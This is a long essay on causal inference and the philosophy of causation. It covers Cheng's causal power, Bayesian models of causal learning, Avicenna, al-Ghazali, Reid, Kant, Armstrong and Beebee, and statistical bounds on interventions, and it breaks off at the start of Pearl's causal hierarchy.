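ΔP can understate a cause's strength when the effect is already common. Suppose a drug gives a headache to half of the people who would not otherwise have one. In a group where nobody would otherwise have a headache, it raises the rate from 0 to 0.5. In a group where half would have one anyway, it can affect only the other half, so it raises the rate from 0.5 to 0.75. ΔP is 0.5 in the first group and 0.25 in the second, though the drug is equally potent in both.

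In 1997 the psychologist Patricia Cheng proposed a measure that corrects for this. Suppose that other causes produce the effect with probability *b*, and that the factor, acting independently of them, produces it with probability *q*. The effect fails to occur only if both fail, so

1 − P(effect | factor) = (1 − *b*)(1 − *q*)

Without the factor, only the other causes are at work, so *b* is P(effect | no factor). Solving for *q* gives the factor's causal power:

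*q* = ΔP / (1 − P(effect | no factor))

| Case | Rate with factor | Rate without | ΔP | Causal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, nobody else has a headache | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Drug, half already have one | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Drug, everyone already has one | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |
| Barometer and storms | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The undefined case makes sense. If everyone already has a headache, the trial can't show whether the drug causes headaches, whereas ΔP would suggest that the drug does nothing.

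The barometer scores high because the derivation of Cheng's formula assumes that the other causes of the effect are equally common whether or not the factor is present, but drops in air pressure are far more common on days when the needle falls. Someone who knows about air pressure can limit the comparison to days when it dropped by the same amount, and will find that the needle makes no difference. Without that knowledge, they can't make this comparison and will conclude that barometers are powerful causes of storms.

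The formula also works in reverse. If storms are the candidate cause and needle falls the effect, ΔP is 0.75 and the causal power of storms to make needles fall is 0.78. Learners reject this because they know the needle falls first, a fact the formula does not include.

More basically, *q* is the probability that the factor *produces* the effect. A learner can estimate *q* from the frequencies only by already supposing that some things produce or prevent others. Cheng accepted this and, according to Wu (2026) in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, assumed that her theory describes "an innate component of the process of causal induction". In this she is closer to Kant than to Hume, although she agrees with Hume that people learn from experience which particular things are causes. But innateness is a premise of her theory, and the theory could predict people's judgements correctly without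 establishing it, because an adult who had learned the general idea of causation in infancy would judge in the same way.

### A model that learns what a cause is

Noah Goodman, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum tried to show in 2011 that a learner could acquire the general idea of causation from experience. Their learner is a computer model that compares possible theories by how probable the observations make them. It starts with logic, a notion of one variable depending statistically on another, and some simple perceptual cues, such as whether a person seems to be acting or whether one thing launches another. It also has a symbol that means nothing at first.

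A child might have many toys with switches and lights. In one toy, pressing a button turns on a lamp, and the lamp turns on a buzzer. When the toy runs by itself, the child can see only that the lamp and buzzer go together. But when the child switches the lamp on by hand, the buzzer sounds and the button stays where it was. When the child sounds the buzzer by hand, the lamp stays dark. In every toy, setting one part by hand breaks its link with whatever normally controls it but not with whatever it controls. Learners who notice this can let A stand for events like the child's actions. A then has the role of an intervention, although nobody gave it that meaning.

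The model often learned the right general theory before it learned the individual systems, because evidence from every system bears on the general theory. Simple perceptual cues helped it learn. Goodman and colleagues concluded that an efficient learner needs a powerful way of learning and some perceptual support, but not an inborn idea of causation.

This weakens a common argument for innateness, that children have the idea of causation too early to have learned it. If general ideas can come before particular ones, their early appearance is less surprising. On this account, infants' separate understandings of launching and pushing could also serve as cues to a wider idea. But the result comes from a simulation, so it shows only that such learning is possible, not that children learn this way. The model also starts with a language that can express the right theory, so a good deal is still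 built in.

### Does changing one's mind explain what one thinks?

Wu argues that models of this kind leave out part of what Hume wanted to explain. The models use Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. Suppose someone starts with a probability of 0.5 that falling needles cause storms. If they do, a storm should follow a forced fall with probability 0.9. If they don't, the probability is 0.34, the rate for all days. One forced fall without a storm reduces the probability of the hypothesis to 0.13, and a second reduces it to 0.02.

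The calculation shows how the person should change their mind, but it starts with both hypotheses and doesn't explain how the person came to understand the word "cause". Wu compares this to Richard Jeffrey's example of someone who looks at a cloth by candlelight and revises the probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. The rule for revising them doesn't explain how that person first got the idea of green.

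Wu also argues that giving the right probabilities does not show that a learner can use them. Two machines might, for instance, have to copy or reverse a digit, 0 or 1, according to a hidden rule. One example reveals the rule, and both machines then identify it correctly. Their reported probabilities are identical throughout, but only one machine applies the rule. The other always copies the digit, so it fails whenever the rule is to reverse it.

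Wu accepts that Goodman and colleagues' model learns something new, since its symbol A gains a meaning it did not have. But Wu says the model does not explain why people experience a cause as *making* its effect happen. Hume proposed that this experience comes from the felt transition from one idea to another, and Wu thinks this remains a serious answer.

A defender of the model can reply that there is nothing left to explain. On one view of meaning that Wu discusses, having a concept means using it correctly. A pharmacist who knows what will happen if patients take or skip a drug, and who looks for an interfering factor when the drug fails, understands that the drug causes recovery, whatever she feels when she thinks about it. Wu could answer that she may have had the feeling elsewhere, since Wu allows that people can acquire the idea of necessity in one area and use it in another. But then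 it's hard to see what could count as evidence against Wu's view, except a person who reasons normally about causes and has never had the feeling.

Another reply is that our sense that one event makes another happen may come from vision. People who watch a display in which one square appears to launch another have a vivid impression of this, even though neither square moves the other. Wu agrees that this is a serious alternative to Hume's account, but notes that Goodman and colleagues take such perceptual cues as given and don't explain what it is like to experience them.

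Wu is right that a rule for revising the probabilities of hypotheses can't by itself supply the hypotheses. This is an objection to the view that people need only count what follows what. It is a weaker objection to Goodman and colleagues, who never relied on the rule alone, and it gives no special support to Hume. His step from a felt transition to an idea of necessity is still unexplained, whereas the symbol in the model is at least used to distinguish setting a lamp from watching it.

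## Is there an intuition of necessary connection, and can it be trusted?

Many philosophers agree that nobody observes a necessary connection but still think it reasonable to believe in one, on the basis of reason, common sense or a special faculty. A felt transition or an impression of launching might explain why people have this belief, but these philosophers try to show that the belief is true, or at least that doubting it is a mistake.

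### Avicenna on a purgative

The Persian philosopher Avicenna (about 980–1037) asked how scientists learn general truths that they do not deduce from anything more basic. Aristotle's followers answered that it was by induction, but McGinnis (2003) explains in *Scientific Methodologies in Medieval Islam* that Avicenna rejected this. Seven centuries before Hume, he pointed out that the senses never show that two things must go together.

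Avicenna preferred a method he called *tajriba*, which McGinnis translates as "experimentation" and the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science as "tried and tested experience". His example is scammony, a plant related to bindweed. Physicians had seen patients pass yellow bile whenever they took it. Avicenna's reasoning is roughly this:

1. Purging follows scammony always or for the most part.
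2. What happens by chance does not happen always or for the most part.
3. So purging does not follow scammony by chance.
4. So something in the nature of scammony produces the purging.

Avicenna reaches the last step by elimination. If scammony purged merely because it is a physical body, every body would purge, so the power must belong to the kind of thing it is. He doesn't claim to know how the power works. Ancient physicians had disagreed about whether drugs acted by their mixture of hot and wet, by the shape of their atoms or by blocking pores.

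Avicenna says that frequent observation gives knowledge only when combined with a syllogism, a deduction from two premises. The premise about chance supplies what the observations lack, and nobody learns it by watching scammony. McGinnis reconstructs the syllogism differently: whatever has the power to purge causes purging, scammony has that power, and so scammony causes purging. He objects that one can construct an equally good syllogism for a false conclusion. This is a fair criticism of a premise that already contains the word "power".

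The premise about chance is sound if "for the most part" means far more often than expected by chance. But it needs no special insight, because anyone can calculate how unlikely a coincidence is, as with the barometer and the storms. The inference from this premise to the nature of scammony is much weaker. Storms follow falls in the barometer's needle for the most part, and not by chance, but nothing in the nature of the needle produces storms.

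Avicenna knew that his method could mislead, and he described three ways:

- The cause may lie in a wider kind. All human beings die, and all are rational animals, but they die because they are animals and not because they are rational.
- The cause may be a feature that always accompanies the one observed. Animals with kidneys also have hearts. Ancient physicians thought the heart kept the blood warm, so someone who noticed only the kidneys would credit the wrong organ.
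- The cause may lie in a narrower group. Someone who had met only black people might conclude that it is human nature to be black.

His remedy is to state the conditions under which the observations were made. Physicians may say that the scammony familiar to them purges bile unless something prevents it, but they should allow that scammony in another country might not. This works well when the cause is specific to a narrower group, such as local scammony. It doesn't help when the cause is another feature that always accompanies the one observed. "Barometers like ours, in this climate, fall before storms" is suitably cautious, but it gives no more information about what causes storms than "Barometers fall before storms."

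### Al-Ghazali on cotton and fire

Al-Ghazali (1058–1111), a Persian theologian, attacked the belief in natural causes in *The Incoherence of the Philosophers*. He argues that when cotton touches fire and burns, observation shows that the burning happens *with* the contact, but not that it happens *by* the contact. He thought that God burns the cotton, either directly or through angels, and that fire, being lifeless, does nothing. Al-Ghazali shared this argument with the earlier theologian al-Baqillani, and McGinnis summarises it as the claim that repetition may reveal only God's habit of producing two things together.

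This directly challenges Avicenna's last step. Al-Ghazali can agree that cotton does not burn by chance, because what God does by regular habit is not chance. He denies only that the regularity comes from the nature of fire. His objection has the same form as the barometer case, with God in place of air pressure.

Al-Ghazali also describes a man, blind from birth, whose sight is restored in the daytime. The man has never heard of night and day. He sees colours whenever he opens his eyes, and concludes that open, healthy eyes are enough to make him see. It seems inconceivable to him that he could open them and see nothing. Then the sun sets, and he learns that he also needed light. His conviction felt like an insight into necessity, but it was only the result of a uniform experience that had never included darkness.

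The obvious objection to al-Ghazali is that if nothing in nature is necessary, a book left at home might have turned into an animal by the time its owner returns. He answers that this is possible, but that God has given people the knowledge that it doesn't happen. Someone without his theology can't use this answer, though Hume's appeal to habit serves a similar purpose. Observation supports al-Ghazali's account no better than Avicenna's, since nobody sees God burn the cotton either. His argument does show that regular sequence is compatible with more than one account of what produces it.

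### Reid's jury

Thomas Reid defended a different claim, the causal principle that whatever begins to exist must have a cause. In *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man* (1785), he counted it among the first principles of common sense. Reid thought that a first principle needs no proof, because everyone who understands it believes it and relies on it.

Hume argued in the *Treatise* that nobody can prove the causal principle, that whatever begins to exist has a cause. People can think of something coming into existence without thinking of a cause, so he saw no contradiction in its beginning without one. Reid agreed that the existing proofs were bad but denied that whatever people can conceive is possible. He had a point, since a pupil can suppose that 91 is prime without noticing any contradiction, although 91 is 7 times 13.

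Reid also argued that people can't have learned the principle from experience. Experience shows what happens, not what must happen, and the causes of most events are unknown. A man who found his house broken into and reasoned only from experience would have to compare the number of past burglaries with known causes to the number without before deciding whether this one had a cause. Reid also imagines a jury considering a man found dead on the road with his skull fractured and his money gone. One juror, a follower of Hume, insists that they first settle whether the death had a cause.

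Reid's example is funny because nobody would tolerate such a juror, but it proves less than he thought. The jurors don't need to know that every event has a cause, only that fractured skulls do, and they have plenty of experience of how bones break. They would also be wise to look for a cause even if a few events had none, since they can't find one without looking.

Hume would not have sided with the juror. In a letter of 1754 he denied ever claiming that something could arise without a cause. He had said only that people's certainty that this is impossible comes from neither intuition nor demonstration. Kant complained that Reid and other defenders of common sense had missed Hume's point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008). That's a little unfair to Reid, who does address where the certainty comes from in his argument about unknown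 causes. But even if everyone holds a belief, it could still come from habit, as Hume thought.

Even if Reid is right, we cannot use his principle to identify particular causes in nature. He thought that only a being with a will can strictly be a cause, and that natural science discovers the laws by which events happen, not the causes that produce them. So his principle implies that a storm has a cause, but gives us no reason to think that the cause is the air pressure rather than the barometer.

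### Kant's ship and house

Immanuel Kant tried to prove the causal principle, which Reid thought needed no proof. In the Second Analogy of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he contrasts looking at a house with watching a ship drift down a river. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *The CPR* (2015) reproduces the passage in translation. A person who looks at the roof of the house and then at the foundations does not think that the house has changed, but the same person, seeing the ship upstream and then downstream, thinks that something has happened.

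The argument is easier to follow in steps:

1. People's perceptions always come one after another, whether or not the thing they perceive is changing.
2. So the fact that one perception follows another does not show that one state of the thing followed another.
3. Nobody can settle the matter by perceiving time itself and reading off when each state existed.
4. People perceive an event, rather than an unchanging thing, only if they treat the order of their perceptions as fixed by the thing. They could have looked at the foundations before the roof, but they could not have seen the ship downstream first.
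5. They can treat the order as fixed only by assuming a rule by which the later state follows necessarily from something earlier, which is to assume a cause.
6. So anyone who experiences an event already takes it to have a cause.
7. So every event that people can experience has a cause.

Kant restricts the conclusion to things as people experience them, and makes no claim about things as they are in themselves. If he is right, people do not get the idea of a cause from observing sequences of events, as Hume thought, because they need the idea to observe such sequences at all. On Kant's view the causal principle is a condition of experiencing events, not an intuition in the sense of something that simply strikes people as true.

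Arthur Lovejoy (1906) called the argument one of the most spectacular non sequiturs in the history of philosophy, and P. F. Strawson made the same charge in 1966. Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, identifies the supposed error as inferring one necessity from another. If the ship moved downstream and someone watched it in normal conditions, they had to see it upstream first. It doesn't follow that the ship had to move downstream. Spectators at a chess match must see the moves in the order the players make them, but the players could have made different ones.

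The charge is decisive against anyone who infers from the fixed order in which people perceived an event that the event was necessary. Kant's defenders say he argues instead that a person can take two perceptions as evidence of a change only by assuming a cause. On this reading, the argument depends on the fifth step.

Mattey, in *Lecture Notes*, gives Hume a good reply to that step. Sensations already arrive in an order, so someone who now sees the ship downstream and remembers seeing it upstream seems to have all they need to place one before the other. Kant would answer that the mind orders its perceptions and does not simply receive them in order. But this is part of his own theory of perception, and Hume has no reason to accept it.

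Mattey finds a better argument in how people know that an event really happened. Someone who thinks they saw the ship move, but isn't sure, may check whether there was a current or a wind. People use causes to tell real events from imagined ones. But Hume can say that a rule with no known exceptions is good enough for this, even if exceptions remain possible.

Arthur Schopenhauer pointed out in the nineteenth century that one event can objectively follow another without being caused by it. If a man leaves his house and a tile then falls from the roof and hits him, the fall really did follow his leaving, but his leaving did not cause it. Kant can reasonably reply that each event needs some cause, which need not be the event before it. But then the fixed order in which people see two events can't show that one caused the other.

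According to Hutton, Strawson accepted that related considerations support some degree of causal order. This weaker conclusion is plausible. If ships, houses and everything else changed without any pattern, people could hardly tell a movement of the ship from a movement of their own eyes. But a world with many reliable patterns and a few lawless events would be orderly enough for people to tell the two apart.

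### Some cause, or a law?

Hutton distinguishes two versions of the principle that Kant might have been trying to prove:

- The weak version is that every event has some cause.
- The strong version is that every event belongs to some kind K, and has a cause belonging to some kind L, such that necessarily every event of kind L causes one of kind K.

On the weak version, damp could make one phone fail even if no law connected damp with phone failure. The strong version rules this out, which matters for repetition because only a law guarantees that the next case will be like the last.

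Gerd Buchdahl held that the Second Analogy establishes only the weak version, and that for Kant, as for Hume, particular laws are generalisations from experience. Hutton disagrees, because Kant repeatedly writes that an event follows "always and necessarily". He thinks Kant took the idea of a law to be part of the idea of a cause, so the two versions meant the same to Kant. That is probably the best reading of the text, but it does not help Kant against an opponent such as Elizabeth Anscombe, who denied that a cause must always have the same effect. Kant's examples of the ship and the house give her no reason to accept his definition.

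Graciela De Pierris and Michael Friedman think, in their Stanford Encyclopedia article, that Kant was also trying to solve the problem of induction. Vatansever (2018) argues in *Kant's Response to Hume in the Second Analogy* that Kant proves there are strict causal laws but does not prove that nature is uniform enough for induction to work. These are different claims. If every event fell under a strict law, but each law covered a kind of event that happened only once, no one could use past cases to predict anything.

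Kant's example shows that the argument settles little about particular causes. People notice that a stone is warm whenever the sun has shone on it for a while. By adding the concept of cause, Kant says, they can turn this observed rule into the law that the sun warms the stone. But a person could add the same concept to the barometer record and conclude that falling needles cause storms. Kant does not claim that anyone could discover particular laws without experience, so something other than the concept must show where to apply it.

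De Pierris and Friedman find the missing procedure in Kant's treatment of Newton. It starts from the observed orbits of planets and moons, then uses the law of inertia and mathematics to show that each body accelerates towards the one it orbits, by an amount that falls with the square of the distance. The law that action equals reaction helps extend this to an attraction between all bodies. Kant thought he could prove the two laws of motion without experiment, which would explain how a law learned from observation could also be necessary. Hume thought people had learned the laws of motion from experience too. In any case, the procedure would not help most people with most causal questions, because no comparable chain of reasoning leads from the laws of motion to which food made someone ill.

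### Is necessity the best explanation?

Other philosophers treat necessity as a hypothesis that earns its place by explaining what people observe. The Australian philosopher David Armstrong, in *What is a Law of Nature?* (1983), defended a theory on which a law is a relation of necessity between properties. If being bread necessitates being nourishing, then every loaf must nourish. Armstrong thought this theory could solve the problem of induction in two steps:

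1. Every loaf that people have observed has nourished. The best explanation is a law that bread nourishes.
2. The law implies that every loaf nourishes, including the ones nobody has observed.

He argued that someone who thinks laws are only regularities can't take the first step. For that person, the law just means that both the observed and the unobserved loaves nourish. Such a law can't explain why the observed loaves nourish, because that fact can't explain itself and the unobserved loaves have no bearing on it.

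Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, grants for the sake of argument that necessity explains regularity. But she points out that we have only observed past loaves of bread nourishing people. The hypothesis that bread and nourishment have been necessarily connected *so far* explains those observations just as well, and implies nothing about tomorrow's bread. Armstrong held that his necessity relation is contingent, meaning it might not have linked these two properties. Beebee asks why it could not link them for billions of years and then stop. If it could, Armstrong needs induction to get from "so far" to "always", which is the inference he set out to justify.

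John Foster objected that a law restricted to one period would be inherently puzzling, because it gives some moment an unexplained special significance. Beebee replies that the "so far" hypothesis doesn't imply that the connection will ever end. She compares it to saying that Liverpool have not been scoring because their striker Torres has been injured, which is a perfectly good explanation even though it leaves open when he will be back. She adds that only people who already expect nature to carry on as before find a change in the laws more puzzling than their staying the same. *On Induction* (2013) defends Armstrong, arguing that his solution survives even if the two explanations are equally good.

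Beebee's reply succeeds against Foster's claim to have answered the sceptic about induction. Foster's point still has some force for non-sceptics who already prefer theories that treat all moments alike, but they accept inductions whether or not they believe in necessity.

Galen Strawson argues that if nothing in the nature of things makes the world regular, then the regularity of the whole world is "a complete and continuous fluke", and he thinks it absurd to insist that it is. Bhogal's *Induction and the Glue of the World* discusses Strawson's example of a computer screen, 800 by 400 pixels, on which a random device chooses the colour of every pixel ten times a second. By luck, the screen seems to show a film of a woman walking into a house and putting on a kettle. Nobody who knew how the screen worked would expect to see the kettle boil.

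Beebee (2006), in *Does Anything Hold the Universe Together?*, accepts that a regularity theorist should deny any deeper reason for the world's order, but does not accept that this is absurd. According to Bhogal, she says that the screen is different because people know how it works, whereas they think they know that the universe is orderly. Bhogal finds this puzzling, because someone who came to believe that the order so far was a fluke should surely lose confidence that it will last.

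"Fluke" here can mean either the output of a random process or anything that has no deeper explanation. If a coin is known to be fair, the probability of heads is still one half after 100 heads in a row. But someone who thinks the coin's behaviour has no deeper explanation need not think it is fair. They could start from Laplace's assumptions and give the next head a probability of about 0.99. Regularity theorists say that the order of the world has no deeper explanation, but this does not commit them to thinking that a random process produced it.

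In another of Bhogal's examples, which involves no random device, everyone with a certain gene in a medical sample has anaemia, but a researcher has good reason to think this is a coincidence. Bhogal is right that she should not expect the same pattern outside the sample, and this shows that people should project a pattern only if they think something explains it. But the explanation may be a wider pattern. Beebee notes that facts about emus' weight and wings explain why they don't fly, and that saying they *can't* fly explains much less. Bhogal accepts that most regularity theorists would give this kind of answer, though he thinks a revised version of his argument may still refute their view.

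Even if necessity is the best explanation of order, it need not connect the events that regularly occur together, and believing in it does not tell us which events it does connect. Suppose a storm had followed every fall in a barometer's needle. Armstrong's first step, applied carelessly, would lead us to infer a law that these falls necessitate storms. But a law connecting low pressure with both would explain the observations at least as well.

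### Abraham on production

Michael Abraham says that people grasp particular causes directly. In his series on causality, he defines a cause by three components. A causes B only if

- A comes before B, which he writes as *t*(A) < *t*(B);
- B depends logically on A, written A → B;
- A physically produces B, written A ⇒ B.

A kick that sends a ball flying meets three conditions for causation. The kick comes before the flight, the flight depends on the kick, and the kick produces the flight. Tuesday comes before Wednesday, and Wednesday depends on it, but Tuesday does not produce Wednesday. A sunrise on Tuesday comes before the fall of a government on Thursday, but the fall does not depend on the sunrise. Philosophers disagree about whether dependence, the logical component of causation, requires only that the first event be sufficient for the second, or also that it be necessary.

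Abraham illustrates the components with Talmudic law about people who look after other people's property. A man hides money in a forest, where it might burn but where thieves are unlikely to look:

| What the guardian did | What happened | Components, according to Abraham | Must he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hid the money in the forest | It burned | Time, dependence, production | Yes |
| Hid the money in the forest | Thieves took it | Time, dependence | Yes, after some dispute |
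| Left an animal unlocked | It wandered off and died a natural death | Time only | No |

The comparison between the animal and the money illustrates dependence well, since the animal would have died anyway, but the comparison between fire and theft illustrates production poorly. In both cases the man put the money somewhere and something else destroyed or removed it. The difference is that fire was the danger that made his choice careless. Abraham says that "production" in this example is legal, not physical, but then the law can't show that physical production exists.

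His case for physical production rests on intuition. In *Q&A* (2024), an exchange with a reader, he says Hume was undoubtedly right that people see the kick and then the flight, but never see the kick produce the flight. He adds that Kant offered a failed alternative instead of a real criticism. But he rejects Hume's assumption that knowledge of the world must come from observation, because he counts intuition as a second, fallible source of such knowledge.

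Abraham supports this with a remark about physics. Newton's second law, F = ma, relates force to acceleration, and both sides of the equation have the same status. Yet physicists say that forces cause accelerations and not the reverse. Abraham thinks they are adding an interpretation that the equation does not contain. He is right about the equation, but it does not follow that the interpretation comes from intuition. Physicists can know more about forces than one equation records, for example that a cart speeds up when someone pushes it.

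Abraham also notes that Hume himself took the ordinary idea of a cause to include production, since otherwise he would not have presented his conclusion as an attack on that idea. This is evidence about what the idea includes, and someone could accept it and still say, as Hume did, that people project part of the idea onto the world.

Intuiting that one event produced another would also not justify prediction. Simon Blackburn, whom Beebee discusses, distinguishes a tie between two particular events from something that keeps the whole course of nature in order. Someone who could grasp that this kick produced this flight would know about a tie of the first sort, but would still need a reason to think that the next kick will produce anything. And if probability could show that a particular association is causal, as some of Abraham's critics believe, his faculty would not be needed for that either.

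### Does conviction track the truth?

A fallible faculty can still be a good source of knowledge. People trust their eyesight although it is fallible, and they have ways of finding out when it is wrong. They can check whether a stick in water is bent by taking it out or running a hand along it, and whether two lines differ in length by measuring them.

The intuition of production is hard to test in a similar way. A person can kick the ball again, vary the kick, or see whether the ball ever moves without one, but these tests all concern time order and dependence. If production affects their results, people can discover it by ordinary observation and don't need a special faculty. If it doesn't, nobody can detect the faculty's mistakes, so nobody can establish a record of its successes.

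Abraham could answer that people can't check their senses without relying on them, and that intuition deserves the same allowance. This reply has some force. But touch and sight are separate sources that could disagree and usually don't, which is some reason to trust both, while no second source confirms the intuition of production.

Causal intuition has a mixed record where it can be checked. People who watch Michotte's squares see a launch that never happens. Seventeenth-century mechanical philosophers thought that pushing by contact was the only kind of causation reason could fully understand. As De Pierris and Friedman recount, Leibniz and Christiaan Huygens found Newton's attraction across empty space unintelligible and insisted that whirlpools of invisible matter must push the planets along. Kant later argued, without relying on experiment, that attraction must act immediately across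 empty space. In 2017 astronomers detected gravitational waves and light from the same collision of neutron stars, 130 million light years away. The two signals arrived within about two seconds of each other, so gravity's effects take time to travel. Leibniz and Kant were therefore both wrong about gravity, though each was confident that reason required his view.

Quantum physics also raises a difficulty for the causal principle. According to its most common interpretations, nothing determines when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Other interpretations restore a hidden determining cause, and nobody has shown them to be wrong. A defender of the weak version can also say that the atom's instability causes its decay without fixing when it happens. But if the strong version were evident to anyone who understood it, physicists would not need to argue about it.

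Convictions about causes seem reliable where people have had many chances to learn from their mistakes. A mechanic who hears an engine and immediately blames a worn bearing is usually right, because she has opened a lot of engines. Her conviction deserves trust because of that experience, so it cannot justify learning from experience.

### Who has to prove what?

Abraham puts the burden of proof on anyone who denies the causal principle or denies that causes produce their effects. Whether this is fair depends on the claim.

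It is usually fair to presume that an event has some cause. If a plumber suggests that a pipe burst for no reason, the plumber should have to justify that. In the barometer example, the claim that something connects the needle's falls with the storms is very well supported by a calculation about chance, without any help from intuition. The claim is also safe because it is so general that it would be true whether the needle caused the storms, the storms caused the needle to fall, or the air pressure caused both. A person who can't find a cause can always say that it is hidden, so the causal principle is easy to keep, but its survival is not much evidence for it.

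"A causes B" is a much riskier claim than "B has some cause", because something else might cause B. Al-Ghazali's man was right that something enabled him to see colours but wrong about what was enough. Someone who knew nothing about air pressure might feel equally sure that storms have a cause and that the barometer needle is that cause. Learning about pressure would refute only the second belief. So anyone who claims that A causes B should have to rule out the alternatives, however certain they feel.

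It is harder to say who bears the burden of proof on whether a necessary connection lies behind every regularity. Strawson is right that regularity theorists go beyond the evidence if they insist that there is definitely no such connection. Abraham also goes beyond it when he concludes from an untestable intuition that causes produce their effects, though he admits that nothing is certain. Someone who makes neither claim doesn't have to prove anything to either side, and can still investigate whether a drug works.

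## How much about causes follows from associations alone?

Some people think probability theory can prove a cause from repetition, without any special insight into causes. In *David Hume and Causality*, Abraham answers a reader who argues this from the example of ball A striking ball B, after which B moves. If A did not cause the movement, it was extremely improbable that B would move just then instead of staying where it was. If A did cause it, the movement was almost certain. The reader concludes that A very probably caused it. Abraham replies that nobody can measure such probabilities, and that the reader has only restated the intuition that things happen because of causes.

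### Ten strikes and three hypotheses

Bayes's theorem provides a test of both claims. For two hypotheses H and K, it takes the form

P(H | evidence) / P(K | evidence) = [P(evidence | H) / P(evidence | K)] × [P(H) / P(K)]

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours H over K.

Suppose the table is shaky, so that B starts to roll in one second out of every ten even when nothing touches it. If A's strikes make no difference, the probability that B starts to roll in the second after a strike is 1/10, and the probability that this happens after each of ten strikes is 1 in 10 billion. If A's strikes always move B, the probability is 1. The likelihood ratio is therefore 10 billion to 1 in favour of causation. Someone who began by thinking chance a million times more likely than causation would now think causation 10,000 times more likely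 than chance.

Abraham's reply fails against this part of the argument. Anyone can measure how often B rolls on its own by watching it when nothing strikes it. The calculation also doesn't assume that events have causes, since it weighs the chance hypothesis fairly and could favor it.

But "A did not cause the movement" covers more than chance. A machine under the table might use magnets to bring A up to B and then move B away. On this hypothesis too, B moves after every strike with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio between it and causation by A stays at exactly 1, as it did for the green and grue emeralds. The table shows what happens to someone who starts with a probability of 0.50 for causation, 0.49 for chance and 0.01 for the hidden machine:

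| Strikes followed by movement | A moves B | Chance | Hidden machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 0.088 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.980 | 0.0000000001 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.980 | practically 0 | 0.020 |

Ten strikes are enough to rule out chance, and the next 999,990 change nothing. After all million strikes, causation by A is still 50 times as probable as the machine explanation, as it was at the start.

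The computer behind Michotte's launching displays is a real hidden machine, yet the reader's argument would prove that the first square launches the second. In a follow-up comment, the reader's side appeals to the rule of preferring the theory that predicts events more accurately. That is a good rule, but it doesn't help us choose between theories that predict the same events.

Abraham is therefore right that something besides the repetitions must favour A over the machine. It could be an intuition, but it could equally be our experience that few tables have magnets under them.

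### Two machines with the same record

The hidden machine illustrates a general limit on what observations can establish, and two simpler machines can prove it. Each has two lamps, X and Y, which can change once a minute. In the copying machine, a coin toss determines whether X is on, and Y copies X. In the hidden-coin machine, one coin toss sets both lamps, and neither lamp affects the other.

Statisticians write do(X on) for an intervention that switches X on.

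| | Copying machine | Hidden-coin machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both lamps on | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both lamps off | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Only one lamp on | 0 | 0 |
| P(Y on \| X on) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y on \| do(X on)) | 1 | 1/2 |

If someone switches X on by hand in the copying machine, Y will always light up, because Y still copies X. In the hidden-coin machine, Y still follows the coin, so it will light up only half the time. But the first three rows are identical, so any record made just by watching the lamps, however long, is equally probable with either machine.

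The association need not be perfect. The 100 days of barometer readings fit both of these accounts exactly:

- The needle falls on 30 per cent of days. Its fall causes a storm with probability 0.9, and on other days a storm comes with probability 0.1.
- The air pressure drops on a third of days. The needle falls on 90 per cent of those days and on no others. Storms come on 90 per cent of the days with a drop and on 6 per cent of the rest, whatever the needle does.

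On both accounts, the needle falls and there is a storm on 27 per cent of days, the needle falls without a storm on 3 per cent, a storm comes without a fall on 7 per cent, and neither happens on 63 per cent. If someone forces the needle down, the probability of a storm is 0.9 on the first account and 0.34 on the second.

A cause can also leave no association at all. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give an example that amounts to four equally common kinds of patient:

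| Kind | Do doctors treat them? | Do they recover? | Would they recover if treated? | Would they recover if untreated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no |

Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones, so the records contain no sign that the treatment works. But if doctors treated everyone, three quarters would recover, because the treatment helps only the fourth kind of patient, and doctors never give it to them. A thermostat is a less contrived example. A good one runs the boiler harder on cold days to keep the room at the same temperature, so the boiler's output may have almost no association with the room's temperature, even though the boiler heats the room.

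### What a record can rule out

Observations still put some limits on what an intervention could do. On 30 of the 100 days, the needle fell by itself. If a push works just like a natural fall, forcing the needle down on those days would have changed nothing, and the same 27 storms would have come. Nobody knows what a push would have done on the other 70 days, which could have had anywhere from 0 to 70 storms. So P(storm | do(fall)) must lie between 0.27 and 0.97.

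In general, for a possible cause x and an outcome y,

P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x)

where P(x, y) is the proportion of cases with both. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, use an equivalent inequality, which holds in every causal model of the kind they consider. Applied to days when someone holds the needle up, it puts the probability of a storm between 0.07 and 0.37.

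The effect of the needle is the difference between these two probabilities, which lies between 0.27 − 0.37 = −0.10 and 0.97 − 0.07 = 0.90. The upper limit is the proportion of days on which the fall and the storm both happened or neither did. The lower limit is minus the proportion of days on which only one of them happened.

The same is true of any two yes-or-no factors. Without any data, the effect of one factor on another could be anything from −1 to 1. Knowing the association halves the width of that range, but the range always includes zero. So the association by itself can rule out a large effect in one direction, but it can never show that there is any effect. For the two lamps, the range runs from 0 to 1, with the hidden-coin machine at 0 and the copying machine at 1.

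### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of question about a system:

1. Association: how probable is y among cases where x happens? This is P(y | x).
2. Intervention: how probable would y be if someone brought x about? This is P(y | do(x)).
3. Counterfactual: would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it? Such questions compare what would happen to the same individual under different interventions.

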